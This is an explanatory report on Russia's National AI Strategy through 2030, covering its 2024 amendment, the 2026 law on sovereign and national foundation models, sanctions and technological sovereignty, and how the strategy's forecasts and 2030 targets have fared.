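# Russia's National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence through 2030

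## What the strategy is and how it expects AI to develop

The National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence through 2030 is Russia's main planning document for artificial intelligence (AI). President Vladimir Putin approved it on 10 October 2019 with Decree No. 490, and amended both the decree and the strategy on 15 February 2024 with Decree No. 124. The strategy covers why Russia wants AI, the state's tasks in developing it, and the results due by 2024 and by 2030. It also includes a short account of how AI has developed and where it may lead, which has become outdated faster than the rest of the document.

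The 2019 and 2024 texts differ mostly because large general-purpose models appeared in between. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a full English translation of the 2019 text, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). *Об основных направлениях развития технологий искусственного интеллекта как инструмента научных исследований* (Осадчук, 2025) is a helpful guide to the 2024 text and reviews the provisions that bear on scientific research. Evgeny Osadchuk, who wrote it, is from Digital Economy, a non-profit organisation that is part of the Russian government's planning system and helped with the revision.

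### From decree to budget

A presidential strategy in Russia takes effect mainly through the other documents that officials must then write or revise. Paragraph 2 of the 2019 text places the strategy under the 2014 federal law on strategic planning and three earlier presidential decrees. Paragraph 3 makes it the basis for the programmes of ministries, regions, state corporations and state-owned companies, where these concern AI. Documents of this type also influence legislation. *Контуры развития информационного законодательства в контексте документов стратегического развития Российской Федерации* (Дейнеко, 2024) dates the first of them to the early 1990s and counts them, along with technical change, among the influences on Russian information law.

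In the 2019 decree and strategy, the chain from signature to spending runs like this:

1. The president approves the strategy by decree and gives the Government its orders.
2. The Government writes an action plan together with an association of AI companies and research organisations. The plan must contain a list of indicators (the measures by which the Government reports progress), a method for calculating each one, target values for 2024 and 2030, the measures meant to reach them, and the risks to carrying them out.
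3. The Government sets up a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence", a budgeted programme inside the larger national programme "Digital Economy". The decree gave it until 15 December 2019 to do so.
4. Each year from 2020 to 2030 the Government puts money for the strategy into the draft federal budget. State development institutions, state companies and private investors are supposed to add their own.
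5. The Government monitors the work and reports to the president once a year.
6. Every three years the president amends the strategy. The Government and the association prepare the proposals and a joint expert report, which has to take account of the monitoring results and of how AI itself has moved.

Most of the numbers are added at the second step. The 2019 text refers to a "significant increase" in various areas and leaves the Government to decide how much is significant.

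The strategy fell behind schedule early. According to *National strategy*, a page on the government's National portal in the field of AI, the federal project was approved in 2021, more than a year after the deadline. The first three-yearly revision was due in October 2022 but came in February 2024. This second delay may have helped the strategy. A revision published on time would have missed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, the event that did most to make the 2019 text outdated, by a few weeks, since it came at the end of November 2022.

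### Who is responsible

The 2019 text assigns the work to federal and regional authorities, academies of sciences, universities, foundations, state companies and private business, and a Government Commission on Digital Development coordinates them. Paragraph 54 orders the creation of an association for business, a role now filled by the AI Alliance, an association of Russian companies. Businesses also take part through the AI working group of Osadchuk's organisation, which includes members from universities and federal ministries. Osadchuk recounts that the group took an active part in the 2023 work on the revision. Companies that stand to gain from state support for AI therefore help draft the aims of that support and the indicators for judging it. The federal project has a separate leadership, with Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, as curator and Grigory Borisenko as manager.

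On 26 February 2026 Putin moved coordination closer to the presidency by creating, by decree, a presidential commission on the development of AI technologies. According to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*, the commission will coordinate federal and regional authorities and the Bank of Russia. It will also work out measures for Russian "technological leadership" in AI, covering foundation models, computing capacity, electronic components and electricity. These tasks are more concrete than any the 2019 text gave the Government Commission, and the inclusion of electricity reflects how much computing newer models need.

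Putin then chaired a Kremlin meeting on AI on 10 April 2026. According to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026), the new commission brings together the presidential administration, the Government, business and outside experts, and its remit includes education reform, risk assessment and AI in the defence sector. Heads of ministries must now publish regular reports on their use of AI, which adds a public check alongside the annual report that the Government must give the president.

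The same meeting called for a national plan to bring AI into all key sectors by 2030. NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* quotes an earlier speech in which Putin asked the Government and regional leaders for a plan to introduce generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), arguing that it would create demand for Russian foundation models. The Government had a draft by 24 November 2026. *Кабмин подготовил проект плана по внедрению искусственного интеллекта* (2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper Парламентская газета, describes a plan for using existing technology in the economy, with a separate strand for agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own).

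Two days later, at AI Journey, an annual conference that the state-controlled bank Sber hosts in Moscow, Putin proposed updating the strategy itself. Балакирев (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*, quotes him as proposing to update the national AI strategy "designed to 2036" and to approve a national action plan. Read literally, this describes a strategy that already runs to 2036, but the one in force, which Putin signed in 2019 and amended in 2024, ends in 2030, as Коммерсантъ's *Путин предложил обновить национальную стратегию по ИИ* (2026) also notes. Most likely, 2036 is the end year of the updated version. Коммерсантъ also reports that Putin wants to "adjust" the action plan, but in the quoted speech he proposes to "approve" it, which fits a plan that the Government had only just drafted.

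On 27 November 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said the update was still to come ("we will update it") and cited the strategy's economic target for 2030 as current (ПРАЙМ, *Чернышенко анонсировал актуализацию стратегии развития ИИ в России*, 2026). No new decree had appeared by early December 2026. If one comes in the first months of 2027, it will match the three-year cycle of the 2019 text almost exactly.

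### Goals and objectives

Paragraph 23 of the 2019 text gives AI development in Russia three goals: a better standard and quality of life for the population, national security and the rule of law, and a lastingly competitive economy, including "leading positions the world over" in AI. The third goal carries most of the detail that comes after. Paragraph 24 turns the goals into six objectives:

- support scientific research, so that AI develops rapidly;
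- develop software that uses AI;
- make data more available and better in quality;
- make hardware more available;
- train more specialists and teach the public what AI is good for;
- build a system of rules for the social relations that AI creates.

CSET's English translation of the first objective refers to "rapid" development, but the Russian original in Президент Российской Федерации's *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019) uses *operezhayushchee*, which means getting ahead of something or someone. The objective is therefore a policy aim to develop faster than others, not a prediction of how fast the technology will advance.

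The six objectives rest on a simple economic scheme. Under paragraph 26, the state should increase both the supply of Russian AI products that can compete worldwide and the demand for AI products among Russian citizens, companies and public bodies. The principle of technological sovereignty, under which Russia should rely mainly on domestic technology, links these aims. The 2026 national plan focuses almost entirely on increasing demand.

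### What the 2024 amendment added

Decree No. 124 is 40 pages long, according to Werner (2024) in *Russia Updates National AI Strategy*, which also mentions a deadline of 1 July 2024 for making AI development part of a wider programme. DataGuidance's *Russia*, a legal news summary, lists "dataset", "artificial intelligence model", "large generative models" and "strong artificial intelligence" among the decree's new definitions. The 2019 text had already defined a dataset and described strong AI, though it did not list strong AI among its basic concepts. The new subject was models, which were absent from the 2019 list of AI technologies. That list consisted of computer vision, language processing, speech recognition and synthesis, decision support and a catch-all category of "prospective" techniques.

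Three additions or changes of emphasis in the research provisions that Osadchuk reviews matter for the strategy's picture of AI. Under these provisions, the state should support the development and adaptation of large foundation models, including new architectures and methods for building them. It should fund research that uses AI as a scientific tool as well as research on AI itself. It should also create and support AI research centres, of which 12 existed when Osadchuk wrote.

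The review defines a large foundation model as one that has at least one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and serves many different tasks. It also distinguishes large language models, which interpret and produce text, from large generative models, which work across text, images, video and other data.

The threshold of one billion parameters is low. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion and would have met it. The threshold therefore does little to identify the most capable systems, or to separate the models that matter for an economy or for security from the thousands that people can run on a laptop. A federal law on AI that Russia published in July 2026 still uses the same minimum (Interfax, 2026).

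### From expert systems to strong AI

The 2019 text gives a four-paragraph history of AI, beginning with expert systems, programs in which people write down the rules for reaching a decision. It dates these to the 1950s, about a decade earlier than most histories do. Machine learning then replaced them, with systems forming their own rules from data without people listing the possible solutions. Graphics processors and distributed computing made large-scale neural networks practical, and quality rose considerably.

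Paragraph 8 adds two cautions. A machine-learning system needs representative and correctly labelled data to give unbiased answers. Neural networks are also extremely hard to interpret, so people may doubt or overrule their results. The strategy presents this second point chiefly as a reason for low trust in AI, and hence as a possible obstacle to its development.

The rest of the forecast depends on the distinction between weak and strong AI. Weak AI can solve only highly specialised problems. Strong AI would have roughly a person's range of abilities. It could take on many kinds of problems, think, interact with others and adapt to changing conditions. CSET translates the Russian phrase for it, "universal (strong) artificial intelligence", as "artificial general intelligence", the usual English term. Paragraph 9 describes creating strong AI as a complex problem on the border between natural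 science, engineering and the humanities, and acknowledges in one sentence that solving it could have negative as well as positive consequences.

Paragraph 9 also classifies solutions developed with machine learning as "an example of" weak AI. The strategy expects strong AI to come later, from other methods or at least from methods nobody had yet found. This view was common enough in 2019, but it was an uncertain prediction.

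Paragraph 30 of the strategy nonetheless makes strong AI an explicit aim of basic research and sets three priorities for reaching it. The first is to simulate biological decision-making, including that of collective systems such as a bee swarm or an ant hill. The second is to work on autonomous self-learning and on algorithms that adapt to new objectives. The third is to find ways for a system to break a difficult task into parts by itself and to search for and combine solutions. Under paragraph 31, Russia should also lead in the "prospective" techniques from which strong AI might come.

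The third of these priorities has held up well after seven years. AI agents do roughly what it describes, breaking a task into steps and working through them, and they now have their own strand in the Government's draft plan. Imitating swarms and ant hills has contributed much less to progress in AI. The field advanced by training ever larger neural networks on ever more data. None of the three priorities mentions scale, which is odd because paragraph 7 credits computing power with the progress made before the strategy was written.

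Strong AI remains an objective in the 2024 text. According to Osadchuk, the objective is now worded as forming the conditions for its creation, which is more modest than the 2019 call for research aimed at creating it. Universities have adopted the phrase. *Research Directions*, from the HSE AI Research Centre at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, lists conditions for the development of strong AI among the centre's aims, alongside software based on large foundation models. Osadchuk considers large models powerful tools for particular tasks, and strong AI a hypothetical universal intelligence that is "for now" an unattainable ideal. This is a reviewer's interpretation and should not be attributed to the decree, but it shows how someone close to the revision could add large foundation models and still keep the old distinction between weak and strong AI.

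Strong AI, which the 2019 text treated as a distant research goal, now overlaps with a category that Russian law applies to products. Paragraph 9 defines strong AI as able to solve various problems as a person does, and to think, interact and adapt to changing conditions. The July 2026 law describes large foundation models as programs that perform a large number of intellectual tasks at a human level, in pursuit of targets that a human operator sets. That description matches the problem-solving part of the definition but not the rest. Participants at the April 2026 meeting discussed agents that partly close the remaining gap, because they plan tasks, act autonomously and interact with users at a new level.

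### How the forecasts held up

Most of the explicit forecasts in the 2019 text are about money and come from unnamed experts. By the experts' figures, investment in AI tripled from 2014 to 2017, to about $40 billion. They expected the world market for AI-based solutions to grow from $21.5 billion in 2018 to almost $140 billion by 2024, which implies growth of about 37 percent a year. They also expected AI to add at least $1 trillion to the growth of the world economy in 2024.

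The forecast of a $140 billion market for "AI-based solutions" got the direction right and was, if anything, too low. Its accuracy is hard to judge exactly because the 2019 text is unclear about whether the term includes chips, cloud computing and advertising systems. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took in $115 billion from data centres in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Those sales were of equipment, not "solutions" in the strategy's sense, and not every chip went to AI. Still, one supplier's sales came so close to the forecast for the whole market that $140 billion looks like an underestimate of what the world was spending. The forecast of $1 trillion in extra growth is almost impossible to test because national accounts do not separate out AI's contribution.

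The 2019 text gives no date or probability for strong AI, and no intermediate signs by which a reader could tell that it was getting closer. But its claim that machine learning yields only narrow systems amounts to a forecast, and it has failed. Machine-learning models now write, translate, program, analyse images and plan, often within one system. Putin's description of AI has changed accordingly. According to Коммерсантъ, he said in his speech of 26 November 2026 that AI had reached a qualitatively different level of autonomy, which policy must take into account.

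The 2019 text describes two possible futures for Russia but only one for AI. Russia could join the group of world leaders (paragraph 17), or it could develop and use too little competitive AI, in which case paragraph 18 warns that progress on its scientific priorities will slow and it will fall behind economically and technologically. Which future it gets depends on how well it carries out the strategy. In the text's forecast for AI itself, the technology spreads, the market grows, and strong AI remains a hard problem for basic research. It includes no scenario in which AI stalls or advances much faster than expected, or in which strong AI arrives before 2030 and upsets the plans for jobs, data and microprocessors in the later paragraphs.

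The provisions of the 2024 text that Osadchuk reviews contain no date for strong AI and no set of scenarios. These provisions deal with research, so other parts of the amended strategy could still include a date or scenarios. The addition of large foundation models looks more like an effort to catch up with past progress than preparation for further progress.

Paragraph 57 of the 2019 text provided a way to fill this gap. It calls for research into the future course of AI and its social and ethical effects, and requires officials to take the results into account when they make decisions. *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (Институт развития информационного общества, 2024) reports that Chernyshenko chaired a government foresight session on basic AI research on 30 May 2024. The Higher School of Economics (HSE) has a longer exercise, in which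 experts weigh several scenarios for AI and choose the ones they prefer. HSE dates the start of that work to February 2024, around the time the amended strategy was approved, so the scenarios came too late for the 2024 text. The version with a horizon of 2036 is the first that could use them.

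## Rivalry with other states and technological independence

The 2019 text treats foreign rivalry mainly as a business matter. According to paragraph 16, a few leading participants in the world AI market are trying to secure their dominance by putting up barriers to everyone else. It names no company or country and gives no example of a barrier. Under paragraph 17, Russia must carry out the strategy to join the world leaders "and consequently" to gain technological independence. Paragraph 19 makes this independence a binding principle, technological sovereignty, which calls for "the necessary level" of self-sufficiency and the predominant use of domestic technology.

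Paragraph 19 doesn't quite follow from paragraph 17. In paragraph 17, independence results from leadership, since a country whose companies are among the best in the world has little need for foreign products. Under paragraph 19, domestic technology should predominate whether or not it has reached that standard. A ministry that switches to a weaker Russian product makes the country more independent but less competitive, and the strategy gives no rule for choosing between independence and competitiveness. It also doesn't define "necessary".

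### Independence with foreign help

The same strategy relies heavily on the outside world, as CSET's translation shows. Easier immigration and employment rules are meant to attract world-class foreign specialists (paragraph 45), who would help end Russia's shortage of experts by 2030 (paragraph 47). Russian programmers should contribute to international open-source libraries of freely available code, and by 2024 should have created some that are used worldwide (paragraphs 34 and 35). Russian AI should win a significant share of the global market (paragraph 12), and the state should remove administrative barriers to exporting civilian AI products (paragraph 49).

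Open-source code is compatible with sovereignty because a foreign author cannot take back a library that a Russian developer has downloaded. Foreign specialists and customers are less dependable, because they can leave or their governments can forbid them to deal with Russia. The 2019 strategy aimed at a strong position in an open world market and had no plan for losing access to it, so it was coherent only while Russia's relations with richer countries remained tolerable.

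### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia lost much of that access after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when Western governments imposed sanctions and tighter export controls. An embargo now covers the Nvidia chips that companies use to train large models, including the A100, the H100 and their successors, according to bne IntelliNews's *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Russian companies evaded the embargo for a while through unofficial importers. Citing the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, bne IntelliNews reports that this trade shrank from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026.

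In a summary of the 2024 amendment, TASS quotes a new passage on "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries", the Russian government's term for states that have imposed sanctions on it. According to the passage, these measures and other economic changes in 2022 and 2023 created new challenges, including too little computing capacity, underdeveloped domestic AI and a lack of skilled staff. Another addition refers to decisions by unfriendly states to restrict access to AI technology, and attributes them to unfair competition. The 2019 text had attributed barriers to market leaders rather than governments. The quoted passages do not mention the war that prompted the restrictions.

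The 2019 text already called for Russian microprocessors as fast and efficient as the world's best by 2024, and for specialised data centres based on Russian chips by 2030. This was an industrial ambition when Russian companies could buy Nvidia's products. Once sanctions barred those sales, domestic hardware became the only long-term supply that no foreign government could cut off.

Putin had made the political case for the amendment on 24 November 2023, at the AI Journey conference. He called the "monopolistic dominance" of foreign AI in Russia unacceptable and dangerous, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*, and promised a more ambitious strategy. He also wanted Russia to become one of the world's "most comfortable jurisdictions" for developing AI, according to www1.ru's *Supercomputers, access to technology from the school bench* (2023). Two months before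 the speech, he had ordered the Government to fund AI research every year, including work on large language models, according to an AFP report in The Moscow Times (2023).

The complaint about a monopoly had some basis. GZERO Media cites a Stanford University count of significant machine-learning systems in which the United States had 16, the United Kingdom eight, China three and Russia one. China has since narrowed the gap. In *Технологии искусственного интеллекта как основа обеспечения технологического суверенитета* (Панцерев, 2026), Konstantin Pantserev of Saint Petersburg State University reports 69 notable models for the United States and 35 for China in 2025. The two counts may not use the same criteria, but China is now clearly a second large supplier of AI.

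Putin's case combined a fear of dependence with an objection to Western values. He said Western models reflect "that part of Western ethics" to which Russia objects, as quoted in an opinion article in The Moscow Times. These worries call for different remedies. To address the objection to values, a Russian company can download a foreign model's freely available weights (its trained parameters) and retrain the model until its answers suit the Russian authorities, without building one from scratch. Guarding against being cut off is harder because it also requires chips, data centres and people who could build the next model if foreign companies stopped sharing theirs.

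### Sovereign and national models

Federal Law No. 243-FZ of July 2026, on large foundation models, is Russia's first law on AI. Its main innovation is to create two statuses for Russian models, "sovereign" and "national". It leaves most of the details to the Government. The law firm Firm.One notes in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) that the law also gives the president the power to approve the national AI strategy.

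Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists three conditions that apply to both:

- The Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship must control more than half of the votes in the company that develops the model.
- The model must process users' requests and store data in data centres that are in Russia and belong to Russian entities.
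- The model must pass a check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure that the Government has yet to set.

The developer of a sovereign model must do all the work itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. This extends to the initial coefficients, the numbers from which training starts, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A national model can include foreign components, even another company's foundation model, as long as they have an open-source licence. Denuo cites the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek as examples that Russian businesses already build on.

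The looser "national" category makes room for Russian models built on foreign ones. Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five leading Russian models and concluded that all except Sber's GigaChat were based on Alibaba's Qwen, bne IntelliNews reports. A newspaper's tests are limited evidence, but Yandex, Russia's largest search company, confirms in its own documentation that it started training its Alice AI model from Qwen's weights, which took about a tenth of the time needed to start from random ones. Alice AI could therefore qualify as national but hardly as sovereign. GigaChat looks like the only candidate for sovereign status among the five, although its developers acknowledge DeepSeek's V3 as an inspiration, and it failed some fairly basic tasks in the newspaper's tests.

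An earlier draft of the law would have excluded most of these models from both categories. In March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development proposed requiring sovereign and national models to be created by Russians, entirely in Russia, using data from Russian sources, according to www1.ru's *Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law on sovereign AI* (2026). The final law relaxed this rule, evidently because legislators preferred a definition that existing products could meet. Parliament also dropped a proposed ban on cross-border AI solutions.

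Under either status, the Government can offer developers money, property, guarantees and information (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). Developers can train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or if the work is freely accessible. The Government also sets the terms on which they can use data from state information systems. In return, they must take security measures, write operating rules that cover updating and retiring the model, and keep enough technical documentation for others to assess whether the model is safe to use.

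The largest potential benefit is a protected market. The Government can decide where only sovereign or national models are allowed, and Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) mentions government information systems as one such area. Foreign models remain legal elsewhere. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), the rules on the two statuses take effect on 1 March 2027, and models already in use in a restricted sector on that date can stay until 1 September 2032 if their data remains in Russia. This gives companies that depend on a foreign model more than five years to replace it.

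Such protection could create the same barriers in Russia that paragraph 16 identifies as a problem abroad. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the Russian software company InfoWatch, believes that the law will entrench Sber and Yandex as a duopoly. Firm.One warns that the high cost of entering the market, together with state support and reserved sectors, could lead the competition authority to treat developers of sovereign and national models as dominant companies. Paragraph 19 of the 2019 text also makes competition between Russian AI organisations a binding principle, so the law may advance technological sovereignty while weakening that competition.

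### The fear of a switch-off

In his 26 November 2026 speech proposing an update to the strategy, Putin returned to both of his 2023 arguments. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) quotes him as saying that Russia must not end up in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. He wanted Russia to set its own requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models. He said that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of users without their noticing. But he warned against excessive bans and said that blocking technologies was impossible.

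Putin's proposals were mostly about helping domestic models spread. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua lists four in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略* (2026). He proposed that Russia digitise more reliable data for training, make it easier for its own models to find users and investors, and use AI more widely in research. He also proposed that every mobile operating system in Russia have a settings page where users can choose an AI model or agent, including a Russian one. This would reduce the influence of foreign phone software on which AI Russians use, without banning foreign models.

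The most obvious way to disable Russian AI from abroad is still through its foreign chips. Nvidia can now work out from network delays which country a chip is operating in, and can block chips in Russia, according to bne IntelliNews. The legal criteria for a sovereign model, as the law firms describe them, cover the ownership and location of the data centre but not the origin of its chips. A model could therefore be legally sovereign and still run on American hardware. The Government could restrict the origin of chips in its detailed rules, but doing so now would leave developers with very little hardware to run their models on.

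### Military AI and foreign partners

The 2019 text is a civilian document. It includes national security among its goals but sets no military objectives and does not contain the word "weapon". Paragraph 19 prohibits using AI to intentionally harm people or organisations, a principle that would be hard to apply to an army.

Russian companies have put AI into drones for the war. Ukraine has sanctioned 39 people and 55 companies (43 Russian, ten Chinese and two Belarusian) linked to this work, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *President enacts NSDC decision on sanctions against companies*. Ukraine is a party to the war, and a sanctions list is an accusation rather than a technical study. Still, the list shows how much the strategy leaves out. In November 2026, Putin said that AI could become an even more powerful weapon, including in military use.

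Foreign partners get only slightly more attention. The 2019 text supports exchanges of specialists and joint work on standards, and mentions demand for Russian digital services in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc of Russia and several neighbours. It names no partner country, and cooperation has developed through separate decisions. Putin has ordered closer work with China on AI, according to www1.ru's *President of Russia instructed to support regions in the use of AI* (2025). In his 2023 speech he suggested using Russia's upcoming presidency of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, to examine the ethics of AI models. In December 2024 the parliamentary assembly of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, adopted recommendations for its members' national AI and robotics laws, with national security as the stated purpose.

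Pantserev goes further and proposes that companies across the Eurasian Economic Union develop AI together, since training a model from scratch is expensive. The neighbours he discusses have so far taken the cheaper option of adapting a foreign model. Kazakhstan's KAZ-LLM and Kyrgyzstan's AkylAI chatbot both build on Llama, the open model from the American company Meta. A joint Eurasian model would have to be better than the free foreign models that Russia's partners can already use.

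### A cure for a self-inflicted problem?

The case for technological sovereignty became much stronger in 2022. The 2019 text warned of barriers, and within three years Russia could no longer legally buy the most important AI chips. Pantserev argues that its dominance lets the United States decide which countries receive its technology and on what terms, and that storing a country's data abroad gives the host government a means of pressure. Some degree of self-sufficiency is a reasonable response to export controls.

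His estimate that Russia is only about a year behind is much less convincing. He bases it on the launch dates of early Russian and Western language models, which show when Russian developers started but not how far behind they are now. He also names Yandex's own YaLM 2.0 as the basis of Alice AI, although Yandex's documentation describes training from Qwen.

Critics reply that Russia brought much of the weakness on itself. The opinion article in The Moscow Times, written a week after Putin's 2023 speech, blames the invasion for driving out technical talent, squeezing investment, cutting off access to chips and isolating Russian science. It says the Russian state planned to spend 5.2 billion roubles (about $57 million) on AI research in 2024, and that the American government spent fifty times as much in 2022. According to GZERO Media, Russian officials distrusted Yandex, left it largely out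 of their AI planning and relied on state companies such as Sber.

The critics are largely right about the cause. The embargo was a response to the invasion, and the 2019 plan to recruit foreign experts and win foreign customers depended on relations that the invasion destroyed. Self-sufficiency is not necessarily a bad policy for a country already under sanctions, but it is now harder to carry out because building a domestic industry takes the people, money and equipment that Russia lost.

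So far Russia has changed suppliers more than it has become independent. The article in The Moscow Times predicted that Russia would adopt Chinese models instead of building its own and would have to accept being the junior partner. The prediction about models has largely come true, through open licences and without any formal agreement. Those licences let Russian companies keep using the versions they have already downloaded. If Alibaba stopped publishing new ones, Yandex could keep its current model but would have to train the next generation without newer Qwen models. The supply of Chinese chips is even less secure, because their makers serve domestic customers first and Russian buyers face a wait of years, according to bne IntelliNews.

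## The targets for 2024 and 2030 and how they have fared

The 2019 text sets deadlines of 2024 and 2030 but gives few numerical targets. By 2024 Russia needed a "significant increase" in AI papers in leading journals, citations of those papers and registered inventions, as well as many more people with AI expertise. By 2030 its universities should be among the world's best in AI, and the shortage of specialists should be over. The clearest target, in paragraph 43, is for Russian microprocessors to match their foreign equivalents in speed and energy efficiency by 2024.

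CSET objected in 2019 that the metrics for judging progress were "vague" and that it was unclear whether the Government had secured the money. It expected delays because nobody had the means to enforce the strategy. It was right about the delays. It was also right about the metrics, because the strategy left the numbers to later government documents.

Some of those numbers appeared in August 2020 in *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект"* (2020), the federal project's "passport", or schedule of yearly results. Officials planned to raise the number of Russian papers at top-ranked AI conferences from 33 in 2019 to 90 in 2024, and the number of AI specialists trained each year from 650 to 4,241. They also wanted to measure how satisfied people interested in developing AI were with working conditions in Russia, but left the baseline and targets blank until there was a method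 for measuring this.

### The 2024 numbers

The 2024 amendment added numerical targets to the strategy itself. TASS reported several of them when Putin signed the decree. The online magazine Gateway to Russia gives a longer list in *How AI is developing in Russia*, and bne IntelliNews' *Russia's AI ambitions may hit the wall* (2024) adds a target for computing power.

Later results are scarce, and different bodies measured them in different ways. On public trust, a presentation by Avetisyan (2025) cites a December 2024 poll by VCIOM, a state-owned pollster. On industry readiness, Averyanov's economics thesis, *Совершенствование методологии стратегирования сферы искусственного интеллекта инновационной экономики России* (2025), cites a 2023 government index. The newest GDP figure is a forecast by Sber, reported in PLUSworld's *AI to add 1.8 trillion rubles to Russia's GDP in 2025* (2025).

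| Indicator | Baseline (2022) | Target for 2030 | Latest comparable or related result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development and deployment services, per year | 12 billion roubles | at least 60 billion roubles | — |
| University graduates in AI, per year | about 3,000 | 15,500 | — |
| AI's contribution to GDP | 0.2 trillion roubles | 11.2 trillion roubles | PLUSworld: 1.8 trillion forecast for 2025 |
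| Spending on AI | 123 billion roubles | 850 billion roubles | — |
| Computing power | — | about ten times the 2024 level | — |
| Public trust in AI | 55% | at least 80% | Avetisyan: 52% in December 2024 |
| Employees using AI at work | — | 80% | — |
| Sectors of the economy ready for AI | 12% | 95% | Averyanov: average readiness of 3.6 out of 10 in 2023 |

The target for AI services is a fivefold increase in eight years, from 12 to 60 billion roubles, which requires the market to grow by about 22 percent a year. At that pace it would have reached about 18 billion roubles in 2024 and 27 billion in 2026. If officials count in current prices, inflation would account for a third or more of the growth needed in 2023 and 2024, when Russian consumer prices rose by 7.4 and 9.5 percent.

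The result also depends heavily on what counts as an AI service. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin put the Russian AI market at almost 650 billion roubles in 2022, according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*. That is more than fifty times the strategy's baseline for the same year and more than ten times its target for 2030, so Mishustin must have been counting much more than services for developing and deploying AI. Under his broader definition, the target would have been met before Putin approved it.

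### Is the GDP target annual or cumulative?

Official statements differ on what the 11.2 trillion roubles measure. In September 2023, a few months before the amendment, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko's office put extra GDP growth at 11.2 trillion roubles "total by 2030", according to TASS's *Russia's GDP to receive over $114.4 bln due to massive introduction*. This sounds like a sum over several years. The law firm KKMP likewise describes the target as an "aggregate contribution" in *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry*.

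But an aggregate can also be a sum across industries rather than years. The Higher School of Economics uses the word this way in *Экономический эффект от внедрения технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2025), which forecasts an aggregate contribution from all industries of 11.6 trillion roubles in 2030 and 46.5 trillion in 2035. The strategy's baseline is also a figure for a single year. And according to TRT World's *Russian PM* (2024), Mishustin said the effect would add almost 6 percent to GDP, which is close to 10 or 11 trillion roubles as a share of one year's GDP at the time. The target is therefore more likely to be an annual contribution, reached in 2030, although the wording from Chernyshenko's office counts against this.

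If 11.2 trillion roubles is AI's annual contribution in 2030, that contribution must grow by about 65 percent a year from the 2022 baseline. If it is the total for 2022 to 2030, growth of 43 percent a year is enough, and the contribution in 2030 would be only about a third of 11.2 trillion roubles.

The annual reading also implies a very high return. If AI spending grows at a steady rate from 123 to 850 billion roubles a year, Russia will have spent about 3.5 trillion over the nine years to the end of 2030. AI would then have to add three times that amount in a single year.

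Officials have nonetheless reported quick progress. In November 2022 Chernyshenko expected AI to bring the economy 1 trillion roubles within a couple of years, according to Interfax's *AI implementation in Russia's economy to bring 1-trln-ruble effect in coming years* (2022). Mishustin said in February 2024 that the effect had already reached about that sum, and Chernyshenko repeated the claim in May, according to TASS's *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln*. The reports give no method for calculating this "economic effect", which may not be the same as a contribution to GDP. Companies usually estimate the benefit of AI from higher revenue and lower costs, but revenue that one company wins from a competitor adds nothing to GDP.

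Sber's forecast of 1.8 trillion roubles for 2025 would put Russia ahead of schedule even if the target is read as annual, which would require about 0.9 trillion that year. The forecast comes from Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of the board at Sber. Because Sber sells AI and helps shape the policy, the forecast is weak evidence that the target is achievable.

### Readiness and actual use

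The 95 percent target applies to sectors of the economy, not individual companies. Gateway to Russia and Averyanov both describe it as readiness to adopt AI, while bne IntelliNews describes it as a high level of adoption. Readiness is more likely what the target means, because the federal project already included a yearly readiness index covering ten industries and at least 150 companies. A sector can be ready, with good data and trained staff, even if most of its companies don't yet use AI.

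Figures for AI use vary with the sample. Chernyshenko put adoption at nearly 20 percent in 2022, but only for medium-sized and large companies in certain industries. In March 2024 he said that a third of Russian companies used AI, according to TASS's *Third of Russian companies use artificial intelligence*. He was probably rounding up the 31.5 percent that Averyanov cites from the government's 2023 index, which is an average for priority industries and about 1.5 times the 2021 figure. An undated survey on Russia's national AI portal found 52.6 percent adoption among more than 1,000 large organisations, and gave a readiness score of 5.4 out of 10. Adoption has almost certainly risen, but a survey of priority industries can't support a claim about Russian companies as a whole.

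The Higher School of Economics runs its own monitoring of AI adoption. *Искусственный интеллект в России* (2025), by Gokhberg, Turovets, Vishnevsky and colleagues, describes two rounds of it, from 2022 to early 2024, which surveyed organisations that already used AI, questioned more than a hundred developers and interviewed experts. The survey covered only users, so it can't show what share of all organisations use AI. The monitoring found that demand came mainly from big business, because many other organisations lacked basic digital systems, money or staff.

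A yes-or-no question about adoption also fails to distinguish organisations that use AI a little from those that use it heavily. According to bne IntelliNews, Sergey Golitsyn, head of AI at the technology company T1, told the newspaper Kommersant that more than 60 percent of organisations spent less than 1 percent of their digital technology budget on AI. Yandex, by contrast, says that more than half of its engineers use AI agents.

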